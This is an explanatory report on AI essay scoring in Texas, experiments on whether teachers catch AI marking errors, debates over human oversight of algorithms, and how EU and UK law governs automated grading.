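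If the state charged $50 for every unsuccessful request in 2026, districts paid about $2.6 million, or roughly $190 for each score that rose. A student's chance of having an answer rescored therefore depends partly on whether the district has the money and staff to request it.

Since December 2025 the state has also rescored some essays without a request. The Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts that it does this when a student is within one point of the next performance level, one of the bands Texas uses to report results. This helps students whose districts would never have asked. However, the automatic rescoring covers students just below a boundary but not those just above it, so more students will reach the higher level even if the first scores were right on average.

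### Why so many scores rise

| Spring | Requests for reading tests | Scores raised | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,758 | not reported | not reported |
| 2025 | 21,620 | nearly 6,200 by late July | 28% |
| 2026 | 64,489 | more than 13,300 | 21% |

Rachel White, an education researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the growth in requests shows that educators who read their students' essays increasingly disagree with the scores. Allison Matney, who directs the Texas Center for School Accountability, thinks more districts have learned that they can request rescores. The falling success rate fits Matney's explanation better, because districts that submit more tests will probably include weaker cases. The new automatic rescores may also have dealt with some of the promising cases first.

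The 2024 total may understate how common rescoring already was. Dallas said it had requested reviews of more than 4,600 answers that year, which is more than the statewide total for reading, so the two figures must be counts of different things.

Critics and defenders of the engine can each cite a statistic that sounds stronger than it is. Nearly 90 per cent of the districts that requested rescoring in 2026 had at least one score raised. But if each request has a one in five chance of success, a district that sends in only ten tests has an 89 per cent chance of at least one raised score. On the state's side, *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports that less than 0.5 per cent of all written reading answers had their scores changed. That percentage assumes that every answer nobody rescored had been scored correctly.

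Ordinary disagreement between scorers could produce much of the success rate. Each essay gets a score from 0 to 3 for ideas and another from 0 to 2 for conventions such as spelling and grammar. When two people scored the same randomly chosen essay in spring 2024, they agreed on the score for a given part 60 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the test. If people had scored every essay and others then rescored a random batch, 26 to 40 per cent of the scores for each part would change. About half of those changes would be increases, so 13 to 20 per cent of scores would rise. The state ignores decreases, so districts would see only the increases. The success rate in 2026 was barely higher than this. The comparison is rough because requests can also cover short answers, on which scorers agree more often.

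A Texas court rejected the rescoring figures as proof of faulty scoring in July 2025, after a group of districts sued the state's education commissioner. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that a rescore can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right'". A disagreement between two human scorers doesn't necessarily show which one was right either.

### Were machines or people to blame?

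Computers had first scored 58 per cent of the answers whose scores the state raised in 2026, and people had scored the other 42 per cent. In spring 2024, people set the score for about 28 per cent of all written reading answers. If that share was similar in 2026, an answer scored by a person was nearly twice as likely to have its score raised after a request as one scored by a computer.

The corrections don't show that people scored less accurately than the engine, because people got harder answers. On the essays that the engine was unsure about, two people gave the same score for one part only 48 to 63 per cent of the time. It would also help to know how many of the 64,489 requests were for answers first scored by people. If districts challenged those answers more often, those answers would make up more of the corrections even if people and the engine were equally accurate. The split is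 still strong evidence that the engine's errors don't account for all the corrections.

The random check gives a fairer comparison because its essays are picked at random, not by the districts or the engine. For each part of an essay, the engine combines the scores of two models. In spring 2024 each model matched a human scorer between 60 and 76 per cent of the time, about as often as two human scorers matched each other. The engine was not generally stricter than the human scorers. Its average score for ideas was slightly higher than theirs on seven of the eight tests, which ranged from third grade to the second year of high school English. Its average score for conventions was higher on four tests and lower on four.

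Cambium also compared the engine's scores with human scores for different groups of students. The average gap was at most 0.05 standard deviations for boys, girls, Black, Latino and white students, poorer students and those still learning English. This is reassuring, because an average over all students can hide systematic bias in how particular groups are scored.

But Cambium was assessing its own product, and had trained the engine on about a sixth of the randomly chosen essays, though the results were similar on essays it had kept out of training. The comparison also left out the essays that got automatic zeros, so it doesn't show whether the rules for giving those zeros were fair. An engine that did well on the 2024 questions could also do badly on later ones.

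### The third-grade scores in Dallas

In 2025 Dallas sent in 5,420 tests for rescoring, and 35 per cent came back with higher scores. The rate was 85 per cent for the roughly 450 third-grade tests and about 30 per cent for the rest. Across the state, about 70 per cent of the third-grade tests that districts sent in got higher scores.

The way Dallas chose tests for rescoring can't easily explain this gap. If the district was very good at spotting essays with scores that were too low, it should have had similar success with older students, unless it chose their tests differently. Something probably went wrong with the third-grade scoring in particular. The district's superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, asked what had happened, and the newspaper reported no answer from the state.

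The increases were also large, with nearly 40 per cent of the cases gaining at least four points out of ten. This may be partly due to how the state calculates scores. An essay that gets zero for ideas automatically gets zero for conventions, such as spelling and grammar, and the final score is the sum of two people's scores or double an expert's. If a rescore raises ideas from 0 to 1 and conventions also deserve a 1, the student gains four points. A small disagreement about a weak essay can therefore look like a large error. This might explain the size of the increases, but not why there were so many in one year group.

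An agency official told another district that such changes came from the natural variability in judging writing and were "not a function of automated scoring itself". This explanation is plausible for the state as a whole, but the official was too confident about third grade unless the agency had found another cause.

The agency says it pauses scoring and reprograms an engine whose scores do not match human scores closely enough, according to The Austin Chronicle. However, this check might miss a fault that people and the engine share. Cambium retrains the engine on scores people gave during the same test season, then compares its scores with theirs. If those people marked one question too strictly, the retrained engine would also score it too strictly, and the two sets of scores would still match. A later rescore by other people could raise many scores at once.

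### The 27,200 students with extra credit

In September 2026 the agency announced that about 27,200 students had received extra credit on their reading tests. That is about twice the number of scores raised on request, but the credit came from a separate review. Menchaca (2026), in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*, reports that the automated scoring engine had scored none of the answers that earned it.

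They were "text entry" answers, in which a student types a number, a word or a short phrase. Every year experts look for answers that don't fit the original scoring rules but still deserve credit. The Gilmer Mirror's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026) quotes an example from the agency, in which the experts may accept "ferst" if the right answer is "first". They reviewed more than 1.6 million tests and raised the scores on about 1.7 per cent, which gives the 27,200. That figure and the 13,300 reflect different problems, so they shouldn't be added together.

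This review helped more students than all the requests did, and no district had to ask or pay for it. Such corrections are also easier to make, because once experts accept a spelling, the state can give credit to everyone who used it, whereas each essay has to be read again.

### Effects on students and schools

In 2025, Dallas asked the state to rescore the tests of 59 students at Thomas Jefferson High School. The state raised 22 of the scores, which moved seven students from failing to passing their English test. Some could skip a remedial class the following year, and one could stay in a basketball class. But rescores arrive weeks after the school year ends, and until then students may believe they have failed.

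Rescores also matter to schools, because Texas rates every school and district from A to F based largely on STAAR results. The state can take control of a district's schools if one of them fails five years in a row. In 2026 Dallas officials estimated that automatic and requested rescores had raised the ratings of five schools, one from D to C and four from C to B, before the state published them.

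Arlington, a city near Dallas, was less fortunate in 2025. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *AI scoring errors on STAAR exams lead Arlington ISD to appeal* (2025) reported that the district had submitted 4,370 rescoring requests on time, but an issue at the agency kept the new scores out of the published ratings. The newspaper later reported that, after the district appealed, six of its schools gained a letter grade and its own rating rose from 76 to 77, but the public had already seen the lower ratings.

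Michelle Rinehart, the superintendent of a small district in West Texas, objects that school ratings treat test scores as exact. This is a problem even if the scoring engine is as accurate as human scorers, because a few disputed essays can move a school across a rating boundary. Rescores that can only raise a score also favour schools in districts that ask for them.

### Would scoring everything by hand be better?

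The state defends the engine mainly on cost. Agency spokesperson Jake Kobersky says that scoring every essay by hand would require four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. The agency has given inconsistent figures for the number of scorers it used to hire. The number fell from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000 in one account and from about 15,000 by almost 10,000 in another, a cut of roughly two-thirds in both cases. The agency puts the savings from 2023 to 2024 at about $9.8 million.

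Delay matters because schools use the results to plan remedial classes, and districts need time to request rescores before scores become final. Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* reported in 2026 that high school scores would stay preliminary until July to allow time for these requests.

Much of the disagreement would remain with hand scoring, so districts would still have a reason to challenge scores near a boundary. David DeMatthews, an education professor at the University of Texas at Austin, is more worried that people may stop checking an engine that has worked well for years. He finds the rescoring results concerning but doesn't consider them decisive evidence that the engine is lowering scores.

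## Can a teacher who checks a machine's mark catch its errors?

Unlike the human scorers in Texas, a teacher who reviews an AI marking tool's output often sees its mark first. This can lead to anchoring, where a number someone has already seen influences their later judgement, whoever supplied it. It can also lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows that it is wrong. In experiments, teachers and tutors corrected some errors, left many others uncorrected, and sometimes rejected correct advice.

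### An experiment with Greek teachers

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this most directly in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*. They gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a short piece of student work from their own subject area, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list labelled each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an AI grading system had.

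The researchers chose the 5 themselves so that it would always be wrong. It was too harsh when four answers were correct and the fair mark was 8, and too lenient when only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. Each teacher saw one of the four versions, chosen at random.

Each teacher then gave a mark from 0 to 10, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair mark. A teacher who simply accepted the 5 was three points out. The average distances were:

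| Suggested mark | "From a colleague" | "From an AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.94 | 1.82 |

The headline finding is that teachers left 22 per cent more error in harsh marks under the AI label. This estimate, a difference of 0.302 points, comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between teachers, such as age and subject. The unadjusted difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or 14 per cent. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks, but that estimate was imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval about −0.63 to 0.41 points), so it doesn't rule out an effect.

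The amount of error that remained under both labels matters more than the label itself. On average, teachers removed about half of the error from harsh marks and little more than a third from lenient ones. Goulas and colleagues write in their introduction that teachers fully closed the gap on lenient AI marks, but in their results about 1.8 points remained.

This was also an unusually easy test. Unlike with an essay, someone had already labelled every answer right or wrong, so a teacher only had to count the correct ones and double the number.

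However, the study was an online survey that took about seven minutes, the reward was a 50-cent donation to charity, and no real student would receive the mark. Teachers might take more care over their own students' work, or less after marking dozens of scripts in an evening.

It is hard to say how much of the remaining error was due to anchoring, because no group of teachers marked the work without seeing the 5. Some may have thought that a weak student deserved something for trying, or that the five answers shouldn't count equally. The averages are also ambiguous, since a gap of 1.5 points could mean that every teacher corrected half the error, or that half corrected all of it and the rest left the mark unchanged.

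Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they saw it as competent and accountable. The evidence for this explanation is weaker. Teachers rated the grader only after giving their own mark, so they may have been justifying that mark. The paper also reports that teachers thought the AI was less able than a colleague, whether it graded harshly or leniently. This is hard to reconcile with its claim that the AI label raised teachers' opinion of the grader's ability.

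The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups were uncertain, but a school has no reason to assume that the teachers most confident with technology will be its best checkers. General scepticism does not seem to protect much either, since the teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1 on a scale from −5 to 5.

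### When reviewers reject good advice

A reviewer can also be too suspicious. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online recruitment site to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, for instance by mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". Participants judged one set of 20 examples unaided and other sets with GPT-4's verdicts. In each set, the researchers chose the examples so that GPT-4 was right on 16 and wrong on four.

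| | Trained tutors | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without AI | 30.4% | 28.6% |
| Wrong with the AI's verdict | 29.7% | 25.8% |
| AI's own error rate | 20% | 20% |

Over the whole experiment, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. The tutors gained almost nothing from seeing its verdict.

Separating the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones makes the reason clearer. On the examples the AI got wrong, tutors were right 48 per cent of the time unaided and 34 per cent after seeing its verdict. The other participants' accuracy fell from 46 to about 25 per cent. Unlike the Greek experiment, this one included judgements made without advice, so it shows that bad advice led people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

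The tutors rejected more of the AI's bad advice than the other participants did, but they also rejected more of its good advice, which cancelled the benefit. They gave a wrong answer on about 21 per cent of the examples that the AI had got right, compared with 13 per cent for the others (estimated from the published averages).

They may have been less expert than the label suggests, since they were 22 years old on average and did no better than the other participants when unaided. The right answers were also a matter of judgement. Two senior tutors labelled the examples, agreeing with a kappa of 0.76, and a third expert settled their disagreements, so some of the tutors' "mistakes" may have been reasonable differences of opinion. The task, judging praise in a few seconds, also differs from marking an exam.

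### When does checking make marks worse?

Whether checking helps depends on how many errors the reviewer fixes and how many new ones the reviewer introduces. Let $e$ be the share of the machine's marks that are wrong. Let $d$ be the share of those wrong marks that the reviewer puts right, and $f$ the share of the machine's right marks that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The share of marks that are wrong after review is:

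$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

The wrong marks that remain after review include machine errors the reviewer missed and errors the reviewer added. Suppose the machine gets 10 per cent of marks wrong, and the reviewer fixes half of these but wrongly changes 3 per cent of the correct ones. Then 5 per cent of all marks are missed errors and 2.7 per cent are added errors, so 7.7 per cent are wrong. In a batch of 10,000 scripts, the reviewer fixes 500 errors and adds 270, for a net gain of 230 correct marks, or about one for every 43 scripts checked.

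Review makes the marks worse if the error rate afterwards is higher than $e$:

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f > e$$

Subtracting $e(1-d)$ from both sides leaves $(1-e)f > ed$, which means that review does harm when:

$$f > \frac{ed}{1-e}$$

In the example, the reviewer would do harm by spoiling more than about 5.6 per cent of the right marks. This limit gets tighter as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right marks to spoil. The same reviewer, with $d$ at 50 per cent and $f$ at 3 per cent, would have these effects on different machines:

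| Wrong before review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|
| 30% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 2% | 3.9% |

This reviewer does more harm than good once the machine's error rate drops below about 5.7 per cent. In practice $d$ and $f$ would probably change too, since a reviewer who rarely sees errors may stop looking for them.

With $e$ at 20 per cent and $d$ at 34 per cent, the tutors in Chen and colleagues' study could have spoiled at most 8.5 per cent of the AI's right answers without doing harm, but they spoiled about 21 per cent.

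Examiners can defend more than one mark for the same essay, so someone first has to decide what counts as an error. A university might choose any mark more than five marks away from the one two examiners agreed on. The formula also treats every error as equally serious. If a machine pulls marks towards the middle, a reviewer who corrects the marks of a few first-class essays but makes a larger number of small errors elsewhere may still be useful, even though the total number of errors rises.

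### Do warnings and explanations help?

An obvious remedy is to warn reviewers that the machine makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested this in three experiments with invented medical images. Participants judged whether a tissue sample showed a disease, which depended only on whether it had more dark or light cells. In the first experiment, a simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was systematically wrong on ten, which all had the same mix of colours.

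Among 175 students, those who read nothing about the AI's accuracy were wrong on 29 per cent of the ten samples. Those who read that 80 per cent of its advice was correct were wrong on 20 per cent, and those who read that 20 per cent was incorrect were wrong on 13 per cent. The two messages give the same accuracy, and the difference between those two groups was small enough to be chance, so it does not show that the wording matters. Only the gap between the group told how much advice was incorrect and the uninformed group was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the samples with advice.

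A second experiment, with 198 adults, tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The warning reduced errors on the samples the AI got wrong from about 30 to 17 per cent. The researchers then switched the AI off and showed participants more samples of the same kind. People who had seen no warning still misjudged about 28 per cent of these samples, while people who had seen it misjudged about 14 per cent.

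This suggests that reviewers can learn a machine's errors and keep making them. Marking software makes systematic errors too, so a teacher who spends a term approving marks in the low 60s for excellent essays might start to think that excellent essays deserve those marks. This is only a possibility, because these experiments didn't involve marking essays.

The warnings didn't remove the problem. In the third experiment, people who had a warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without AI. Knowing that the AI makes mistakes is not enough either. In the first experiment, the uninformed students estimated its error rate at 22 per cent, close to the true 17 per cent, but still followed its bad advice more often than the others.

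Encouragingly, the messages in the first experiment did not appear to make people worse on the samples where the AI was right. A warning that just made reviewers reject everything more often would raise $f$ as well as $d$. But the samples were easy enough to judge that people could tell good advice from bad by looking. A warning might do more harm when the reviewer is less sure of the right answer.

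Explanations have a poorer record. In some rounds, Chen and colleagues showed participants the AI's reasons in writing, which made them more likely to accept its mistakes and had no significant effect on their overall accuracy. Adding written reasons to the verdict raised the share of the AI's mistakes that tutors accepted from 66 to 75 per cent, and the time they took per example from about six seconds to about ten. Highlighting the relevant words instead did not significantly increase acceptance of mistakes, but it didn't improve accuracy either. An AI can easily produce a fluent justification for a wrong mark, and reading it takes time the teacher could have spent on the student's work.

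Two larger trials with teachers could fill some of the gaps. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) registers a plan for about 1,500 teachers to grade work with no AI, with an AI grade, or with an AI grade and a one-sentence reason. Some of the AI's grades would be right and others wrong, so the trial could measure both $d$ and $f$. It would also include a group without AI advice, which the first Greek experiment lacked.

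In the other trial, *Teacher Biases and AI*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026) planned to have 3,000 teachers mark real handwritten work, some of them with an AI assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. They also planned to vary the student's name to see whether AI reduces or increases teachers' biases. In spring 2026 the trial registry listed no results for either trial, and the second was due to run until July.

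### What happens in colleges and classrooms

Teachers who use these tools at work run into the same difficulties, although the evidence for this is much weaker. Jisc, which supports British colleges and universities with technology, began a year-long pilot of AI marking and feedback in 2025. Staff and students at 38 institutions took part, according to its *New findings highlight the benefits of a collaborative approach to AI*. Jisc set few rules but required human oversight whenever AI marked students' work.

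Catching a machine's errors is harder than it sounds. Jisc's *The Practicalities of Keeping the Human in the Loop* (May 2026) describes two problems. In "unintentional steering", the AI's feedback influences the teacher, who then does not review it critically. In "minimal human checking", the teacher glances at the work and the feedback and clicks "next".

Jisc at first attributed minimal checking to a lack of diligence, but then saw some logic in it. The colleges had adopted AI to reduce workload, and it isn't obvious how it does that if a teacher still has to read everything carefully.

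Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reported that AI marking tools might not save academics any time. Tom Moule, who wrote Jisc's account of the trial, told the magazine that the benefit might instead be richer and faster feedback for the same effort. In his own account, he is more optimistic about saving time, provided that teachers make their own notes before they see the AI's draft and let the AI write up the detail.

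These findings come from discussions, feedback forms and conversations with participants. Jisc did not report how many errors the tools made or how many the staff caught, so the pilot shows that the two problems worry people who use the tools, but not how common the problems are. The pilot also provides little evidence about high-stakes grades, since Jisc thinks the tools work best for feedback during a course.

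Student Voice AI's *Jisc's pilot reflections favour formative uses of AI feedback* (2026), a post by a company that sells software for analysing student comments, mentions a fuller Jisc report on 3 November that follows the May findings. According to the post, Jisc found AI most useful for limited tasks such as expanding a teacher's notes.

Teachers do catch some errors. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 teachers in Washington state who tried an AI grading platform in their classes. A marine biology teacher noticed that it had scored some students out of 20 on a test worth 10. Other teachers saw it take off points for things not in the marking criteria. Some students also asked their English teacher whether a grade was accurate, because the comments were so positive and the score was so low.

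Errors like these are easy to notice. A plausible 6 for work that deserved an 8 would be much harder to spot, and the study could not measure how many of those errors teachers missed.

### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argued that requiring a person to check an algorithm can do harm. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Some restricted decisions made entirely by machine, some stressed that officials must be free to use their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human involvement.

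He thought all three approaches assumed that people can check an algorithm's output, and that nobody had tested this assumption properly. The research he reviewed mostly suggested that they cannot. People defer to machines even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. When they do override an algorithm, they tend to pick the wrong cases. American judges, for example, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were frequently harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score.

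His second point is that a faulty algorithm is easier to adopt with a check that everyone wrongly believes works than with no check at all. When something goes wrong, more of the blame also falls on the official who approved the decision, and less on the managers who bought the system or the company that sold it. In a school, that official would be the teacher who clicked "next", even if the school had allowed only two minutes per essay.

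Green also found a contradiction in a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a computer's risk score when sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The score can improve sentencing only by influencing the judge, so it serves no purpose if the judge would have passed the same sentence anyway. Jisc's colleges faced much the same dilemma over how carefully to check the AI's marks.

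He wanted agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that any proposed human check works, and to get public approval. He thought officials who trust a system only if people often override it should improve it or stop using it. He did not want governments to let algorithms decide alone.

One reply is that bad oversight is a reason to design better oversight. Vicente and Matute cite the legal scholar Laux to support the view that laws requiring human oversight should also define the conditions that make it effective. Their own results give this some support, since a two-sentence warning nearly halved the errors in one experiment. Green's own review mentions a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Green objects to assuming that a human check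 works and would accept one that had evidence behind it.

Green compares checked algorithms with the protection that policymakers promised, but a school would usually be choosing between checked machine marks and ordinary human marking, which also has many errors. In Chen and colleagues' study, people with AI did slightly better than people without it, which supports using the machine. But the AI alone did better still, so the result gives little support for adding a human check.

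Marking may also be easier to oversee than the decisions Green had in mind, because a teacher can see the student's answer, while a judge who sees a risk score cannot know whether the defendant will commit another crime. But the Greek teachers also had the answers, already labelled right or wrong, and still left much of the error uncorrected.

Another reason to involve a person, besides accuracy, is to take account of a student's circumstances. Many of the Greek teachers who had reservations about AI grading said that it could not do this. One asked how to grade a child who would be "married off at 12" if she had to repeat the year. In a national exam, changing a mark for that reason would be unfair to everyone else and would count as an error under the formula. But many people would want a classroom teacher, who also decides who moves up to the next year, to have that choice.

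Green uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision. His criticism therefore applies to a teacher who approves machine marks one by one, but not in the same way to random checks like those in Texas, which test the engine as a whole.

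## What does the law require of human oversight in grading?

No single law governs human oversight of grading. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules, but its duties for grading software do not start until December 2027. Data protection law already gives people rights over important decisions that a machine makes alone. In England, Ofqual goes further and requires a person to take part in marking. Probably none of these rules would have stopped the model that set England's grades in 2020. Most apply only to AI or to decisions made without human involvement, and Ofqual maintained that its model was not AI and that people took part in the decisions.

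### Which grading software is high-risk in the EU

The EU AI Act puts heavy duties on AI systems used for the "high-risk" purposes listed in its Annex III. Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, sets out the four uses in education: deciding who gets into an institution, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. Marking and grading fall under the second. The wording covers all levels of education and includes results that only steer what a student learns next, so it could apply to an app that scores a weekly quiz as well as to a final exam.

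The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a guide to this part of the Act, says the Act covers education because AI systems used there may determine the course of a person's education and career, and badly designed ones can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. This reasoning supports regulating final exams much more strongly than it supports regulating weekly quizzes.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. To qualify, the system must be intended for one of four purposes: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, detecting departures from earlier decision patterns, or preparing for an assessment.

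An exam board could probably use this exemption for software that detects drift in examiners' marking. The Act's preamble gives the similar example of software that compares a teacher's grades with that teacher's usual pattern and flags anomalies. The exemption might also cover a tool that expands a teacher's finished notes into fuller feedback, which Jisc found to be one of the best uses of AI. It almost certainly would not cover software that proposes a mark for a teacher to approve, because the proposed mark is meant to influence the decision.

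However, the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work. Marking a named student's essay might count as profiling, and so might checking a named teacher's grading pattern, which makes the preamble's example hard to reconcile with the rule.

The provider, the party that supplies the system, is the first to decide whether the exemption applies. It must record its reasons before selling the system, and must register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, simplified the registration but kept the duty to document the assessment. National authorities can ask to see this documentation.

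### What providers and deployers must do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The Act also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and providers are expected to help reviewers stay aware of it.

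The deployer is the party that uses the system, such as an exam board or a university. Article 26 requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance and tell students that it is using the system in decisions about them. Before using the system, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights and describe how human oversight will work.

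These duties address some of the weaknesses of having people check machine marks. A teacher with two minutes per essay arguably lacks the "necessary support", and a reviewer who needs a manager's permission to change a mark may lack authority. But the duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, people estimated the AI's error rate fairly accurately and still followed its bad advice.

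The Act does not set a minimum share of machine errors that reviewers must catch. "Effectively" could mean that a provider has to test how many they catch, but a provider could also point to an override button and a training course. Providers of marking software normally carry out the required compliance check themselves, because among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones currently involve outside assessors. A regulator might therefore not discover that the oversight doesn't work until after students have received their grades.

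Article 86 gives a student the right to an explanation if a decision based largely on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them and they think it harms their fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The student could learn, for instance, that software had proposed a fail and an examiner had confirmed it, but Article 86 doesn't entitle them to a new mark.

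### When the EU duties start

The AI Act's main rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the amendments were published in the EU's official journal on 24 July and came into force on 27 July. They kept the general date but postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and many national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Date |
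|---|---|
| Staff training in AI (Article 4) | Since February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | Apparently since 2 August 2026, but probably of little use yet |
| High-risk classification, human oversight and deployers' duties (Articles 6, 14 and 26) | From 2 December 2027 |

The preamble to the amendments postpones three sections of the Act. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different chapter, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A student who demanded an explanation in 2026 would probably be told that no grading system was legally high-risk yet.

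A school that uses AI marking must now take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Until July 2026, organisations had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The new wording makes explicit that they need not guarantee any particular level.

A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the high-risk duties start can also keep selling that system without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the 2024 Act set a final compliance deadline of August 2030. A scoring engine that stays the same for years could benefit from the exemption, but a marking tool whose supplier keeps replacing its language model probably could not.

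### Was the 2020 model AI?

In a privacy statement about its grading model, Ofqual (2020) acknowledged that some people called the model an algorithm but maintained that "no artificial intelligence is used".

The AI Act never applied to England's 2020 grades, because the EU passed it in 2024, after the UK had left. Its definition of an AI system still helps show whether a similar law would cover a model like England's. Under that definition, a system must "infer" from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and 2025 guidance from the European Commission also excludes simple predictions, such as those based on a historical average. England's model was more complex than an average because it used national data on how earlier attainment related to grades. But it applied a fixed formula, so Ofqual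 would have had a good argument that the definition didn't cover it.

The same guidance excludes some uses of ordinary regression from the definition, so it is unclear whether the Act covers the simplest scoring engines, such as the Estonian one. A grading formula could therefore fall outside the Act because it is simple, even if it is harmful.

If the Act had applied, Ofqual would probably have been the provider, since it designed the model, and the exam boards would have been the deployers. The most useful duty would have been to let people override the output "in any particular situation". In 2020, the boards' staff could question strange results, but Ofqual's rules required the boards to issue calculated grades. Some of the worst cases might have been prevented if someone had had the authority to replace an individual grade and evidence from the school to justify it. The Act requires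 that someone have this authority, but it doesn't clearly require that they have the school's evidence.

The Act's requirements fit the Irish coding errors better, because providers of high-risk systems must also test those systems and document how they work. But Ireland's model was also a statistical calculation, so it might not have counted as AI under the Act either.

### Decisions that a machine makes alone

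Data protection law applies whether or not a system is AI. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A final grade that decides a university place would almost certainly have such an effect, but a homework mark usually would not. Article 22 makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, all of which require safeguards. For contracts and consent, the safeguards must include the right to have a person intervene and to contest the decision.

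An organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having someone click "approve". Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court reasoned similarly in a case against Uber. It thought Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in blocking some drivers' accounts.

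The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule later that year in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the customer could not get an explanation from anyone, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would not count as having made a decision.

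The ruling did not concern education, but its reasoning could apply to a teacher who approves a machine's marks. If the teacher nearly always keeps the proposed mark, a student could argue that the machine made the decision. A university's records of how often markers changed the machine's proposed marks would be relevant but not conclusive, since few changes could also mean that the machine was accurate. The university would have a stronger defence if it could show that markers had read the work and reached their own view.

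In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled on what explanation people can expect of an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to understand how the system had used her data to reach its result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed a trade secret, a regulator or court would have to weigh that claim against her right to know.

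For a marking engine, such an explanation might be that an essay would have passed with fewer punctuation errors. For a student in 2020, a more uncomfortable explanation would have been that a higher place in the teacher's ranking might have changed the grade, but better coursework would not have unless it changed that ranking.

### Did teachers' rankings make the 2020 grades human decisions?

Article 22 still applied in the UK in summer 2020, and Ofqual argued that the grades were not solely automated. Teachers had produced the estimated grades and rankings, and other school staff had signed them off. "Responsible officers" at the exam boards would then review the results and could reject them. Ofqual added that it profiled schools, not individual candidates.

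The rankings were human judgements about individual students, and the model could not change their order. This makes Ofqual's argument stronger than that of a bank whose clerk merely types in a customer's income. But a student's rank alone doesn't determine the grade. If the model predicts two As, eight Bs and ten Cs for a class of 20, the student whom the teacher ranked third gets a B. No person has considered whether that student deserves a B. The teacher ranked the class weeks earlier, didn't see the result before it became final and couldn't change it.

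In very small classes, the grade depended mainly on the teacher's estimate, so Ofqual's first reason holds up better there.

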